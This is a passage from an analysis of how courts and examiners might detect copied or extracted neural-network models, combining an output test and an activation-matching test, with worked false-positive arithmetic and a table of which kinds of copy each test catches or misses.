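5. The examiner matches the neurons of the two models and measures the activation distances, using thresholds from independent models matched in the same way.

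Suppose owners run an output test on 1,000 services, of which 60 are derived copies, 40 are extracted copies and 900 are independent. The test flags 90% of the derived copies, half of the extracted copies and 5% of the independent models. These rates are invented, but the first is close to what Maho and colleagues found for altered models, and the second to what Godinot and colleagues found for copies trained on labels. The test flags 54 derived copies, 20 extracted copies and 45 independent models, so 38% of the flagged services are independent. A flag from such a test can justify inspecting a service but is not enough to conclude that it uses a copy.

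Suppose the activation test then flags 95% of derived copies and 1% of all other models. On average, it would flag about 51 derived copies and fewer than one of the other 65 models. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but both tests could wrongly flag a model whose developer started from the same public model as the owner.

The second stage removes nearly all the false accusations, but it also clears almost all of the 20 extracted copies that the first stage found. Other copies never reach inspection:

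| Copy | Output test on labels | Activation test with matched neurons | Outcome if both must indicate copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly fine-tuned or pruned | usually detects it | detects it | found |
| Neurons reordered | detects it | should detect it | found |
| Adversarially trained | often misses it | detected it in 2021 | often missed |
| Moved to a task with other labels | usually can't compare the labels | detected it in 2021 | missed |
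| Altered with RemovalNet | probably misses it | missed it on both distances measured | missed |
| Extracted | detects some | probably misses it | missed |

The activation test would work on adversarially trained and transferred copies if the examiner could run it, so a court should accept other grounds for an inspection. These might include evidence that a former employee took the model files, or that a rival product appeared soon after the employee left. The owner could also use a looser threshold in the first stage, but this would lead to more inspections of innocent developers.

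Extracted copies need a different second stage. If the outputs match closely but the activations don't, the examiner could ask for the suspect model's training records, as the Beijing court in effect did when it expected Yiruike to prove independent development. The examiner could also check the owner's server logs for the large number of queries that extraction usually takes.
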